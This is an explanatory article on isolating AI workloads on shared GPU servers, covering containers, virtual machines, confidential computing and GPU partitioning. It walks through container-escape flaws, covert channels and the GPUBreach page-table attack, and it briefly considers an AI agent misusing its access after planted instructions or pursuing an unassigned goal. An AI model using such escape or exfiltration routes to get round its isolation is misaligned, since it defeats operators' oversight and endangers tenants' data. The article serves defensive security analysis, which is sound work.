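# Isolating AI workloads: what hardware and operating systems can guarantee

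## Who shares an AI server, and what isolation has to achieve

Isolation means separating programs that run on the same equipment so that none can read, change or disrupt another. Operating systems have separated the users of shared machines for decades. AI has made this separation more important. Large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), costly chips for parallel arithmetic, and a GPU reserved for one customer costs money even when idle. Red Hat, which sells software for running such machines, describes businesses moving from one customer per server to several. These servers hold customers' prompts, which may contain medical or legal secrets, and model weights, the numbers a developer obtains from an expensive training run.

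A tenant is a customer or team whose workload runs on shared infrastructure. The operator runs the machines and controls their host software, firmware and premises. An isolation boundary is the mechanism that stops one workload from reading, changing or disrupting another. A threat model specifies which adversaries and attacks a design should withstand and which it excludes. To judge an isolation claim, you need to know who the adversary is, what the parties still share, which hardware and software must work correctly, what kind of evidence supports the claim, and what the claim doesn't cover.

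### One request through a rented host

Suppose a model owner rents an eight-GPU server from an operator and uses it to serve two customers, a hospital and a law firm. The hospital's copy of the model runs on GPUs 0 to 3, and the law firm's copy runs on GPUs 4 to 7. The model owner is the operator's tenant, and the two customers are tenants of the model owner's service.

The chipmaker NVIDIA sells one such machine, the DGX H100. It has eight H100 GPUs with 640 GB of memory in total, two 56-core processors (CPUs), 2 TB of system memory, and separate network cards for cluster traffic and for storage. A management controller with its own network port lets administrators reach the machine remotely. NVIDIA ships the server with Ubuntu Linux, the GPU driver and the software for running containers installed.

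When a doctor at the hospital sends a question, it crosses the internet inside an encrypted connection and first reaches an AI gateway. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the gateway picks a server, counts tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and filters content, and that regulations or security policy often require a log of both the request and the answer. Filtering and logging require readable text, so an unencrypted copy of the prompt exists before the GPU server receives anything, and that copy may outlast the conversation.

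On the server, a network card writes the request into system memory, where serving software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source program, handles it. According to its documentation, vLLM uses six processes to run a copy of a model on four GPUs: an API server that handles incoming requests, an engine core that schedules the work, and one worker for each GPU. According to the hosting company Infomaniak, the request passes from the API server to the engine core, where the scheduler allots it space in the KV cache. A GPU then computes the next token, which is sent back to the client. The KV cache stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that the model need not recompute them.

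The prompt stays unencrypted in system memory all this time. The weights were also there unencrypted when the server started, as they moved from disk to GPU. Disk encryption doesn't protect them in memory, because the software has to decrypt the weights to load them.

The driver, the program through which software commands the GPU, moves data from system memory across the PCIe link, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examined an eight-GPU H100 host and treated this link as untrusted, because an attacker on the host can watch or tamper with it. The paper cites earlier work that reconstructed deep-learning models from traffic on the memory and PCIe buses. Encrypting the link would still leave code and data exposed in the GPU's memory, where they must be in plaintext for the GPU to compute on them. On a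 host in its ordinary mode, administrators can also read and alter that memory through address windows that each GPU opens onto the PCIe link. NVIDIA's encrypted mode, GPU confidential computing, is meant to close these windows.

Each of the hospital's four GPUs holds part of the model, so they have to exchange intermediate results for every token. They do this over NVLink, whose links run through switch chips. On the H100 board, NVIDIA connects every GPU to all four switches, so any GPU can exchange data with any other at 900 GB per second, more than 14 times the bandwidth of a PCIe Gen4 connection. The newer B200 board has two switches for its eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Neither layout physically separates GPUs 0 to 3 from GPUs 4 to 7.

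| Place | What lies there in plain form | Who else can reach it on an ordinary host |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway and its logs | Prompts and answers | Whoever runs the gateway or can open the logs |
| System memory | Prompts and answers; weights during loading | The operator's administrators, through the host software |
| PCIe link | Prompts as tokens; weights during loading | Anyone able to tap the link |
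| GPU memory | Weights and KV cache | Host administrators; the next tenant, if nobody clears the memory |
| NVLink and its switches | Intermediate results | Whoever controls the switches; a neighbour's GPUs, if nobody partitions the links |

### Four directions of threat

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in shared AI data centres. Users want their data to stay private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators need protection from malicious code that tenants bring in. In the same draft, they class AI agents (programs in which a model chooses and carries out actions by itself) as data centre insiders. Together, these concerns give four directions of attack.

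The first is between tenants. Someone who controls the law firm's account might try to read the hospital's prompts, or might use so much of a shared link that the hospital's answers slow down.

An attack from the operator's side needs less ingenuity, because the operator already has the necessary access. "The operator" here includes a dishonest employee and anyone who has stolen an administrator's password. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, notes that a cloud provider can read the memory of the virtual machines it hosts without restriction. The management controller, which works independently of the operating system, provides a second way in. According to Guo and Tomlinson, it can change start-up settings, apply firmware updates and control how the machine boots.

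A tenant can also attack the operator by breaking out of the container or virtual machine that holds its code. ANSSI points out that a tenant who escapes may gain an administrator's privileges. With those privileges, the tenant can attack other tenants in any way the operator could.

In the last case, the AI workload itself is the adversary. Suppose the hospital's model works as an agent that writes and runs code. It might misuse its access because an attacker planted instructions in a document, or because it pursues a goal nobody gave it. The model already runs inside the boundary and has legitimate access to the hospital's data, so isolation has to limit what it can reach and send out.

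A boundary that works in one of these directions can be useless in another. A virtual machine confines the tenant's code, but the software underneath can read its contents, so the tenant has no secrecy from the operator. Encrypting the tenant's memory against the host provides that secrecy but does not confine an agent running inside the encrypted region. It may make that problem worse, because the operator can no longer inspect the memory of a workload that misbehaves. ANSSI also notes that memory encryption does not protect an application against weak passwords or database injection.

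Each direction can threaten confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that unauthorised parties cannot read data. The hospital loses it if its prompts leak, and the model owner loses it if someone copies the weights. Integrity means that unauthorised parties cannot add, remove or alter data or code. An operator that secretly swapped in a cheaper model would violate integrity even if it read no prompts. Availability means that the service works when its users need it, and the operator can always prevent that by switching the machine off.

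### What the neighbours still share

The common boundaries form a ladder, and one can order them by what the parties on either side continue to share.

The bottom level is the process, a running program. The kernel, the core of the operating system, gives each process its own range of memory. Two processes still share the kernel and the GPU driver, usually the file system, and often the GPU itself, which they take turns using. Red Hat recommends sharing a GPU this way for development work but warns that turn-taking cannot guarantee full isolation between the processes.

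A container is a packaged program that sees its own files and process list but shares the host's kernel. On a GPU host, it normally shares the driver as well. In Red Hat's example, one tenant needs version 560 of the driver and another needs version 550, but both must use the same version because they share a kernel. A flaw in the shared kernel or driver also affects both tenants.

Each virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, but VMs on the same physical machine share the hypervisor (the software that divides the machine among them), the processors and their caches, the firmware, and perhaps the GPU switches. ANSSI considers that VMs should give adequate confidentiality and integrity against other tenants. A container is isolated by a large general-purpose kernel, which offers an attacker many more ways in than a hypervisor typically does.

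A dedicated machine has only one tenant at a time, which protects tenants from each other while their workloads run, but it also gives each tenant more control over the operator's hardware. The tenant still depends on the operator's network, storage, management systems and staff, and shares the machine with whoever rented it before. Guo and Tomlinson warn that GPU memory may contain a previous task's data if nobody clears it properly. They also warn about attacks on UEFI, the firmware that starts a server. Such attacks can survive a reinstalled operating system, a new disk and a factory reset, and they become feasible when a customer rents a bare server with full control over it.

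A physically separate facility also eliminates shared premises, and the strictest security levels proposed for AI developers tend toward this kind of separation. The owner may also cut the facility's network connection (an air gap) or limit how fast data can leave. Even then, the facility relies on a supply chain it shares with others, and people still enter and leave the building.

### Direct memory access and the links between GPUs

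This ladder describes software that runs on the CPU. GPUs complicate it because they can read and write system memory themselves, through direct memory access (DMA). The documentation for *VFIO*, the Linux kernel's framework for giving programs and VMs direct access to devices, calls DMA by far the most critical aspect of keeping such an environment secure. Without further protection, a tenant who controlled a GPU could use it to read a neighbouring VM's memory, even though the hypervisor separates the two VMs' kernels.

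The remedy is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), hardware that sits between the devices and system memory. It translates every address a device requests and blocks any outside the range allotted to that device. This makes GPU passthrough workable, in which the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one VM. The VM's own driver controls the GPU directly, at nearly full speed, and the IOMMU confines the GPU to that VM's memory.

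The IOMMU can only check traffic that reaches it. Two functions on one card may be connected internally, some bridges pass data between devices without sending it upwards, and some older bridges make all the devices behind them look like a single device. Linux therefore manages devices in IOMMU groups, which are sets of devices it can isolate from all others, and each group can have only one owner at a time. Linux also has a mode with no IOMMU protection, which an administrator turns on with a parameter whose name includes the word "unsafe".

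NVLink is the larger gap. The operator can put the hospital's four GPUs in one VM and the law firm's four in another, both behind a correctly configured IOMMU, and the two groups will still share the same NVLink switches. Red Hat stresses that assigning devices does not isolate the links between them, so the operator has to partition the links separately. In the scheme that NVIDIA documents, each link serves one tenant, each GPU belongs to one partition at a time, and the switches' control software enforces the division. OpenNebula's *NVIDIA Fabric Manager* guide shows that this software can run in a small service VM on each host, while the customers' VMs receive their GPUs but have no access to the switches. Both customers then depend on that service VM to keep their GPUs isolated from each other.

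### Removing the operator from what a tenant must trust

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For an ordinary cloud VM, ANSSI counts the hardware, the host's operating system and hypervisor, and the tenant's own software, which is the only part the tenant controls.

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected region whose contents the host's own software should not be able to read or alter. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines it as an environment that provides a level of assurance that outsiders cannot view data in use, change that data, or change the code. Outsiders include the hypervisor, the administrators and the owner of the machine. A virtual machine that runs entirely inside such a region is a confidential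 VM. The processor keeps a separate encryption key for each confidential VM, decrypts data as it comes in from memory, and encrypts it again before it leaves the chip.

The hospital cannot see any of this happen, so it needs attestation, a report signed by the hardware that lets a remote party check which device and software are running. The report contains the processor model, the firmware version and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the starting code. The chip signs the report with a key it holds, and a chain of certificates links that key to the manufacturer. The hospital, or a service acting for it, should release the keys to its data only after the report passes inspection. If those keys were stored in the software image instead, the operator could read them before the protection began.

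Sources disagree about how well this protects against a hostile operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make attacks economically or logically unattractive, and concedes that states and some academic institutions may weigh the cost differently. ANSSI concludes that the technology is not secure enough against an administrator who carries out targeted, active attacks, and advises anyone worried about this to choose an operator they trust or use dedicated hardware. The Consortium says confidential computing should address physical attacks such as eavesdropping on a memory bus and extracting data from chilled memory chips, but ANSSI reports that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from their security targets. Both agree that the technology does not protect availability.

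Encryption also leaves side channels, which are unintended signals, such as timing, from which an observer can infer a secret. The Consortium gives the example of a cryptographic routine that goes through a secret number bit by bit, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. An observer who measures the chip's power use can tell the two patterns apart and work out the whole number without reading the protected memory. Total running time reveals only roughly how many 1s there are, but that still shortens a search for the number. The programmer can fix this routine by adding a dummy addition for every 0. Few real cases are so simple, and ANSSI notes that vendors do not claim to have dealt with several known side channels.

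A covert channel is an unintended signal that two cooperating parties use to communicate across a boundary. A program in the hospital's VM could flood a shared link for one second to send a 1 and leave it quiet for one second to send a 0, while an accomplice in a neighbouring VM measured how long its own transfers took. Careful programming by the victim can't prevent this, because the sender is sending the message deliberately. Covert channels are the more worrying of the two when the workload itself may be the adversary.

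### Five kinds of evidence

The model owner now has a list of assurances from the operator, and they do not all rest on the same sort of support.

An inspector can check that the configuration is correct, including that the IOMMU is on, that each GPU group belongs to one VM and that the NVLink partitions match the tenants. These checks are worth doing because Red Hat attributes most production failures in shared GPU environments to mismatches between layers rather than to hardware limits, though it gives no figures. Correct settings show that the mechanism is on, but not that it is free of flaws or that the settings will be the same next week.

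Testing checks whether the mechanism holds when someone attacks it. A successful attack shows that it can fail, but a failed attack provides evidence only about what the testers tried and could see. Gu and colleagues marked one of the six data paths they studied as unknown because NVIDIA keeps the software behind it closed. According to ANSSI, trust in the processor vendors' part of confidential computing rests on vendor documentation and this kind of research. As of October 2025, none of the platforms had been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

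Attestation can show remotely that a genuine chip started a particular piece of code in its protected mode. It doesn't check whether the code is sound, so a flawed program can pass. ANSSI explains that the host may add memory to a confidential VM after start-up without this appearing in the attestation report, and that cloud providers often insert their own firmware, which the customer cannot review. Attestation also depends on signing keys staying secret, and researchers have extracted some of these keys from hardware.

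Formal verification uses machine-checked proof to show that a model of a system has stated properties in every case covered, including inputs that no test has tried. The proof applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model matches it. A proof about a hypervisor has to assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes, and if the model doesn't represent time, the proof cannot rule out a timing side channel.

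Physical separation removes the shared component, so nobody has to argue that it is secure. If the hospital's model runs on its own server in its own building, no flaw in a hypervisor will expose it to the law firm, and an auditor can confirm much of this by tracing the cables. This check does not show whether the staff are honest or whether someone altered a chip before delivery. Physical separation also does not stop the hospital's agent from misusing a connection that the hospital has chosen to leave open.

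## Containers on a shared GPU host: the 2025 NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw

Suppose the hospital and the law firm stop using a model that someone else runs for them, and each instead sends the operator its own container image, the bundle of files and settings from which a container starts. The operator runs both on one host. To the hospital, the law firm's image is a stranger's code, and software on the host has to process it before the container's restrictions are fully in place. In July 2025 the Google-owned cloud security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in this step that let whoever supplied an image take over the whole machine.

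### How a container gets a GPU

Docker, a widely used container system, uses a program called runc to create each container. Runc uses the host kernel's namespaces to give the container its own view of files, processes and network, and its control groups to cap the resources the container can use. Then it starts the tenant's program. At this point the container still has no access to a GPU, because only the driver in the host's kernel can control one.

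Linux programs access a device by opening a special file. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a design document for gVisor, a Google project that isolates containers, lists the device files a GPU program needs: one for overall control, one for each GPU, and one for memory that the CPU and GPU both use. Two modules of NVIDIA's driver handle these files, and they run inside the host's kernel with full privileges. The program sends them commands through the ioctl system call, passing a command number and a block of parameters. Bulk data instead moves through memory that the driver makes directly accessible to the program.

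The container also needs NVIDIA's driver libraries, which must match the kernel modules' version. An image built months ago on another machine is unlikely to contain the right ones, so something has to insert the host's copies when the container starts.

As Wiz describes the process, once the NVIDIA Container Toolkit is installed, Docker uses it by default to start containers. For each new container, the toolkit adds a hook, a program that runc calls partway through start-up. The hook runs on the host and gives the container the device files, libraries and tools it needs to use the GPU by placing them in its file system. Runc then applies the remaining restrictions and starts the tenant's program. While the hook runs, some of the container's security controls are not yet active, and the hook is working among files the tenant chose.

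### A privileged program that accepted the tenant's settings

The flaw Wiz disclosed, CVE-2025-23266, was in a hook that sets up compatibility libraries for CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to environment variables, the named settings that a program receives when it starts. Container images routinely define these variables for the tenant's own program. The container standard has several types of hook, and the type NVIDIA used also inherits the image's variables unless the developer configures it not to.

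On Linux, environment variables can influence which libraries a program loads. The hook ran with root (administrator) privileges on the host, and its working directory was the container's file system. A tenant could therefore supply both the variable and the library, and the hook would run the tenant's code with those privileges.

The flaw was more in the design than in the code. Wiz exploited it without corrupting memory, and the kernel's namespaces and control groups worked as intended. They didn't stop the attack because a host program ran the tenant's code outside them from the start. The toolkit has to run with high privilege and handle the tenant's files, so its developers needed to treat everything in the image as hostile, including settings that looked like ordinary configuration.

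NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 in the vulnerability record published by MITRE (2025). An attack needs few privileges, has low complexity and requires no action from another user. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment on 18 July 2025, recording no exploitation but a "total" technical impact.

Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw affected toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, NVIDIA's software for installing the toolkit across a cluster. Toolkit version 1.17.8 and GPU Operator version 25.3.1 fixed it. Administrators who could not upgrade immediately could disable the hook.

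The Hacker News reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments but doesn't explain how Wiz counted. The danger varies between environments because an attacker first has to get an image onto the host. According to Wiz, an attacker could do this through a service that accepts customers' images, by writing to an image repository, or by tricking a developer. A company that runs only its own images on its own rented machines may have the vulnerable software but no other tenants who could attack it. Businesses that rented shared GPUs to customers who bring their own containers were the most exposed.

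### The same setup step, before and after

Wiz had already found a flaw in this step, CVE-2024-0132, in September 2024. The toolkit looked up library files inside the container, noted their paths and then attached the files one by one. An attacker could build an image in which a path led somewhere else by the time the toolkit used it, causing the toolkit to attach the host's file system to the container. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The toolkit attached the host's files as read-only, but Wiz still took full control of the host in its demonstration.

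CSA Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) lists versions up to 1.16.1 as affected. NVIDIA's security team noticed that the company's first fix, in version 1.16.2, was incomplete. Wiz withheld the technical details until version 1.17.4 fixed the remaining flaw, which is tracked separately as CVE-2025-23359.

Wiz found that the flaw was exploitable at several cloud providers. In some cases, an attacker could have used it to compromise an entire cluster shared by several tenants. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also issued a notice that the flaw affected its managed service for Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across many machines (Wiz, 2024).

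The 2024 and 2025 flaws share a cause, but the same precaution did not work against both. Operators could avoid the 2024 flaw by using the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way of describing devices to container software, because CDI bypassed the faulty code. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, however, the 2025 flaw affected only CDI mode, so operators who had adopted CDI and put off upgrading were exposed to it.

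NVIDIA has had to fix this part of the toolkit repeatedly. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* describes another July 2025 flaw, rated 8.5, in which a crafted image could abuse the way a neighbouring hook followed links between files. Another time-of-check error, also rated 8.5, followed on 1 July 2026. It affects the toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-24260*, 2026), and toolkit version 1.19.1 fixes it (Red Hat, *CVE-2026-24260*). NVIDIA says this flaw might allow code execution and higher privileges, but does not call it a container escape and rates the attack complexity as high. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) found no reports of exploitation.

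The toolkit has had at least five serious flaws in under two years. Patches fix each flaw, but the toolkit still has to run a privileged program on files from untrusted users.

### One bug opens every container

With root on the host, the law firm could read the hospital's prompts, copy its model weights or alter the model's answers. Putting each customer in a separate container doesn't limit the damage, because all the containers depend on the same toolkit, driver and kernel, and a flaw in any of these can be enough to break the isolation between them.

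The kernel is the largest of the three, and a tiny mistake in it can be enough to break a container's isolation. Root.cz's *Chyba v nf_tables způsobená jedním vykřičníkem umožňuje získat roota* reports a flaw in the kernel's network-filtering code, CVE-2026-23111, caused by one misplaced exclamation mark. The mark reversed a condition, so when the kernel tried to undo a failed operation, it skipped the items it should have restored. An ordinary user could exploit this to become root and escape a container. The kernel's developers fixed it on 5 February 2026 by changing one line. In June the security company Exodus Intelligence published a full account of how to exploit it, which increased the risk to any host that had not been updated.

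Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count by Depthfirst, an AI security company, of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by the time of its report. Depthfirst concludes that containers are no longer a safe boundary. The company has a commercial interest in raising alarm, and the total gives little indication of how many of these bugs a container could use. One of the article's examples, found by an AI system from XBOW, works only from a container with network-administration rights. Depthfirst's better evidence is CVE-2026-80521, a flaw it disclosed in August. It says that attackers can use the flaw to escape a container, and that the latest Ubuntu release still had no patch when it issued its warning.

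The GPU driver adds kernel code that a container without a GPU would never reach. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* covers a 2026 update that fixed 14 flaws in NVIDIA's drivers and related software, the worst rated 8.8. Two of the flaws could let a user without special rights disrupt the machine. Both were in the Linux code for memory shared between CPU and GPU, which GPU containers can reach through one of the device files they receive. NVIDIA did not describe any of the 14 as a container escape, but the driver runs inside the host's kernel, so an attacker who gains control of the driver also controls the kernel.

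An AI agent that runs its own code in a container is in the same position as a hostile tenant. A later section describes tests of whether agents can escape their containers.

### gVisor: a second kernel, but the same driver

After both of its main discoveries, Wiz advised operators to use at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization, in addition to containers. Several projects try to add such a barrier while keeping the convenience of containers.

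gVisor puts a second kernel between the tenant's program and the host's. This kernel, which the project calls the sentry, is a reimplementation of Linux in the programming language Go that runs as an ordinary restricted process. The tenant's system calls go to the sentry, which handles them itself and turns to the host only when it must. A filter in the host's kernel limits the calls the sentry can make, so an attacker who takes over the sentry still needs a flaw in one of the permitted calls. gVisor's *GPU Support* gives examples of past Linux vulnerabilities that this arrangement blocks.

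GPU commands are the main exception. gVisor can't replace NVIDIA's driver, so the sentry copies each ioctl command it supports and repeats it to the driver on the host. It blocks the commands it doesn't support, which puts some of the driver out of an attacker's reach. But a tenant can still exploit a flaw in a supported command through gVisor. The sentry also doesn't check the memory buffers a program gives the GPU for direct memory access. According to the 2023 design document, gVisor's GPU support was not meant to isolate GPU workloads from one another more strongly than the driver already does.

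The same document describes a weakness in the second line of defence, the host's filter. One of the driver's commands gives access to another set of commands, and the number that selects among them is in memory the filter can't read. The sentry can check that number as long as it works properly. If an attacker has taken over the sentry, the filter is the remaining check, but it can inspect only the first command, which is permitted.

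An operator using gVisor therefore still has to trust the sentry, much of the GPU driver, and a narrow part of the host's kernel. The operator must also trust the toolkit, because Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 affected gVisor, although the final step to full control needed adjusting on some Linux distributions.

gVisor claims "negligible overhead" without giving measurements. The claim is plausible for programs that spend most of their time computing on the GPU, because gVisor intervenes only when they send commands. Compatibility is a clearer cost. gVisor requires an exact match with a supported driver version, and it follows the versions available in Google's own Kubernetes service. This could put an operator in an awkward spot when NVIDIA releases an urgent fix. gVisor's developers insist on prompt driver updates, but the operator can't safely install a new driver until gVisor supports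 it.

### Firecracker and Kata Containers: a kernel and driver for each tenant

Lightweight virtual machines go further by giving each tenant a separate kernel. With GPU passthrough, the driver also runs inside the VM. The law firm could then exploit a bug in that kernel or driver to take control of its VM, but that VM holds only its own workload. To reach the hospital's workload, it would need another flaw, in the hypervisor, the IOMMU or the GPU.

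Firecracker, an open-source program from AWS, creates small virtual machines of this kind, but its support for GPUs was still only a proposal in June 2026. The contributor ShadowCurse (2026) submitted code in April and May to let Firecracker pass physical devices through to a VM. The proposal's documentation names GPUs among the intended devices, but the tests it adds use an NVMe disk. An operator couldn't take a snapshot of a VM with a passed-through device, and so couldn't save a model server that has already started and restore it later. Firecracker would also hide the feature that lets a VM divide one device into several virtual ones.

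Kata Containers runs each container, or group of related containers, in a lightweight VM, while Kubernetes still manages them as usual. Its GPU support is much further along. NVIDIA supplies a component that finds the host's GPUs and prepares them for passthrough. According to Superuser, the magazine of the foundation behind Kata, NVIDIA uses the same setup inside the VM as on an ordinary host. A hook like the one from 2025 would therefore give an attacker root in the attacker's own VM.

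Passthrough complicates running large models because a VM normally hides how devices are connected over PCIe. The driver uses that layout to find fast routes for GPUs to exchange data directly with each other or with a network card. Kata can provide it by presenting a simplified layout or copying the host's. *Superuser*'s account comes from a talk by an NVIDIA engineer and includes no measurements of speed or memory use. The operator also has more work, because every VM has its own kernel and GPU driver to start and keep patched.

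Tenants must still trust the host's kernel under either design. The kernel includes KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and Cybernews reports that the researcher Hyunwoo Kim found four vulnerabilities in KVM. The finder of one KVM bug received a $250,000 bounty. Even so, a hypervisor gives a tenant fewer ways to attack the host than the full Linux kernel does. A later section describes how AWS mathematically proved properties of a small hypervisor.

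Passthrough also ties up hardware, because a customer whose model needs a tenth of a GPU still occupies the whole card unless the operator can divide it. Once several customers share a card, the separate kernels in their virtual machines are no longer enough to ensure that one customer can't reach another's data.

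## Several tenants on one GPU: partitioning and the GPUBreach memory attack

Suppose the hospital and the law firm each need only a small model, and the operator puts both models on one GPU so that less of it sits idle. Their programs may run in separate containers, but the weights and KV caches of both are in the same GPU memory. How well the two are isolated depends on how the operator shares the GPU and on whether the memory chips keep the values written to them.

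### Three ways to share a card

A GPU does its arithmetic in many small compute units, each with its own fast local memory. The units reach the card's main memory through a larger, shared cache. Each program has its own set of addresses, and a page table lists the physical location behind each one. The GPU follows this table when a program reads or writes memory, so the program can't reach a location that its table doesn't list. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the driver creates these tables and keeps them in the GPU's own memory, on the same chips as the tenants' data.

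The simplest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which programs take turns using all the compute units. A waiting program's data can stay in GPU memory.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) is software that lets several programs run on one GPU at the same time. It uses compute units that a single program would leave idle and saves the time spent switching between programs.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a hardware feature of some NVIDIA cards, splits a card into partitions, each with its own compute units and memory. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) reports that an A100 can have up to seven partitions, in any of 19 layouts. An administrator can't resize a partition after creating it.

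| Resource | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute units | All of them, in turns | Shared at the same time | Separate |
| GPU memory | One pool | One pool | Separate share |
| Main cache | Shared | Shared | Separate share |
| Address translation | Separate page tables, shared hardware | Separate page tables, shared hardware | Separate page tables, one translation cache shared |
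| Driver, for containers on one host | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Power and cooling | Shared | Shared | Shared |

Martín and colleagues tested how much one program can slow another by running two copies of an image-recognition network on an A100. The first copy ran at the fastest rate at which it had met every deadline when alone. The second sped up step by step while the researchers counted how often the first missed a deadline. With a medium-sized network, plain sharing did worst, MPS did much better, and MIG kept missed deadlines close to zero. With the largest networks, the first copy missed some deadlines even under MIG once the second ran fast enough. The smallest networks left so much of the card unused that all three methods worked well.

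MIG made some of the networks slower. Two equal partitions use only six of the A100's seven clusters of compute units, and one network could safely process 95 images a second on the whole card but only 76 in one partition. The two largest networks kept their full rates of 52 and 55. This result is hard to reconcile with another test in the same paper, in which the throughput of one of these networks rose in proportion to its partition's size. All the tests used image-recognition networks. A language model uses memory differently and might slow down more or less than they did.

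Partitions on one card also share its power supply. The A100 tests didn't measure the effect of sharing power separately, but tests on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board, show how it can slow programs down. These tests used Green Contexts, an NVIDIA feature that reserves compute units for each program but leaves memory shared. With two networks running, the board came close to its 20-watt limit and its clock speed suddenly fell to about half, slowing both. On a similar board with more power available, the interference almost disappeared.

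### What MIG promises, and a channel it leaves open

According to NVIDIA's documentation, each MIG partition has its own path through the memory system, including its own share of the main cache and memory controllers, so a neighbour's heavy traffic should not use up the partition's bandwidth. This guarantee covers capacity and speed, but not whether tenants can signal to each other.

Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues found such a signal in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023). GPUs store recent page-table lookups in a translation lookaside buffer (TLB) to avoid rereading the table each time. On the Ampere-generation hardware the researchers tested, MIG didn't divide the last level of this buffer between partitions. A program in one partition could fill it with its own lookups, which slowed the lookups of a program in another partition. The first program could use these delays to send data to the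 second.

This covert channel would matter if someone had already secretly installed a malicious program in the hospital's partition and needed a way to get data out. It doesn't let the law firm read the hospital's memory.

Other attacks, called side channels, get information from a victim that isn't cooperating. Lin and colleagues list several on GPUs. One, Leaky DNN (2020), recovered details of deep-learning models from effects that appear when a GPU switches between two programs. Time-slicing makes this easier because the observer and the victim take turns on the same compute units.

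### LeftoverLocals: reading what the last program left

An attacker can read a previous program's data directly, without measuring anything, if that data is still in memory. In January 2024 Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in which some GPUs did not clear a compute unit's local memory before the next program used it. An attacker only had to run a program that read this memory before writing to it.

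On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB each time the victim's program ran a task on the GPU. A query to a seven-billion-parameter language model involves many such tasks and leaked about 181 MB in total. The leftover data included values from the model's last steps. An attacker with the same open model could use these values to work out the text of the answer, even when running in a different container.

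The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination. NVIDIA said its devices were not affected. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, Qualcomm released a firmware patch for some devices, and AMD planned an optional mode that clears local memory between programs. When the flaw was disclosed, some older devices, including Apple's M2 laptops, were still vulnerable.

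Clearing memory fully prevents this kind of leak if the vendor does it everywhere. It doesn't help against an attacker who can change the page tables and read another tenant's data while it is still in use.

### How GPUBreach takes over a page table

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly, at least every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many workstation GPUs. Opening one row repeatedly makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. Causing such flips on purpose is called Rowhammer, an attack that researchers first described for ordinary CPU memory in 2014. Modern chips are designed to detect rows that a program opens unusually often and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers can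 overwhelm this defence by opening many decoy rows as well.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) extended Rowhammer to NVIDIA's GDDR6 cards, using an RTX A6000. The attack flipped bits in the weights of another program's model. In one case, a single flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Tom's Hardware, *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system*). The attacker could do damage this way but couldn't read the victim's data.

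GPUBreach, by a University of Toronto team that included the same researchers, flipped bits in the attacker's own page table instead. Suppose one entry in the law firm's table points to a page of the law firm's data. Flipping one bit in the entry changes the address it points to, by 16 MB in the main demonstration. If the new address holds another of the law firm's page tables, the law firm's program can read and edit that table as if it were ordinary data. It can write any physical address into the table, including the addresses of the hospital's prompts and weights, and the GPU will use that address.

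The difficult part is getting page tables into both the place where a bit will flip and the place where the altered address will point. The driver normally keeps its tables away from user data, but Lin and colleagues discovered that once the first table region is full, the driver allocates the next one from the same pool as user data. A program can therefore influence where a new table goes by filling memory and then freeing a chosen piece. It can tell from small delays when the driver has created a table. Filling the first region in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of data, far more than the card can hold, but the team found a way to do it with about 1 GB.

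GPUBreach tested its attack on an RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory and error correction switched off. Hammering six of the card's memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of which fell in a useful part of a page-table entry. Finding each useful flip took about three hours. After that, the attack took 17 seconds on average, and it worked under both time-slicing and MPS.

With access to all the card's memory, the GPUBreach attack stole secret keys from NVIDIA's library for quantum-resistant encryption. The keys stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attack recovered 44 in 1,000 attempts. It also copied the weights of a language model from a running server.

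In another test, the researchers attacked integrity by changing a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix-arithmetic library. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models still gave answers in the right format, and their speed changed by less than 7%. Checking the weights for damage would not have revealed the cause, because the weights were intact.

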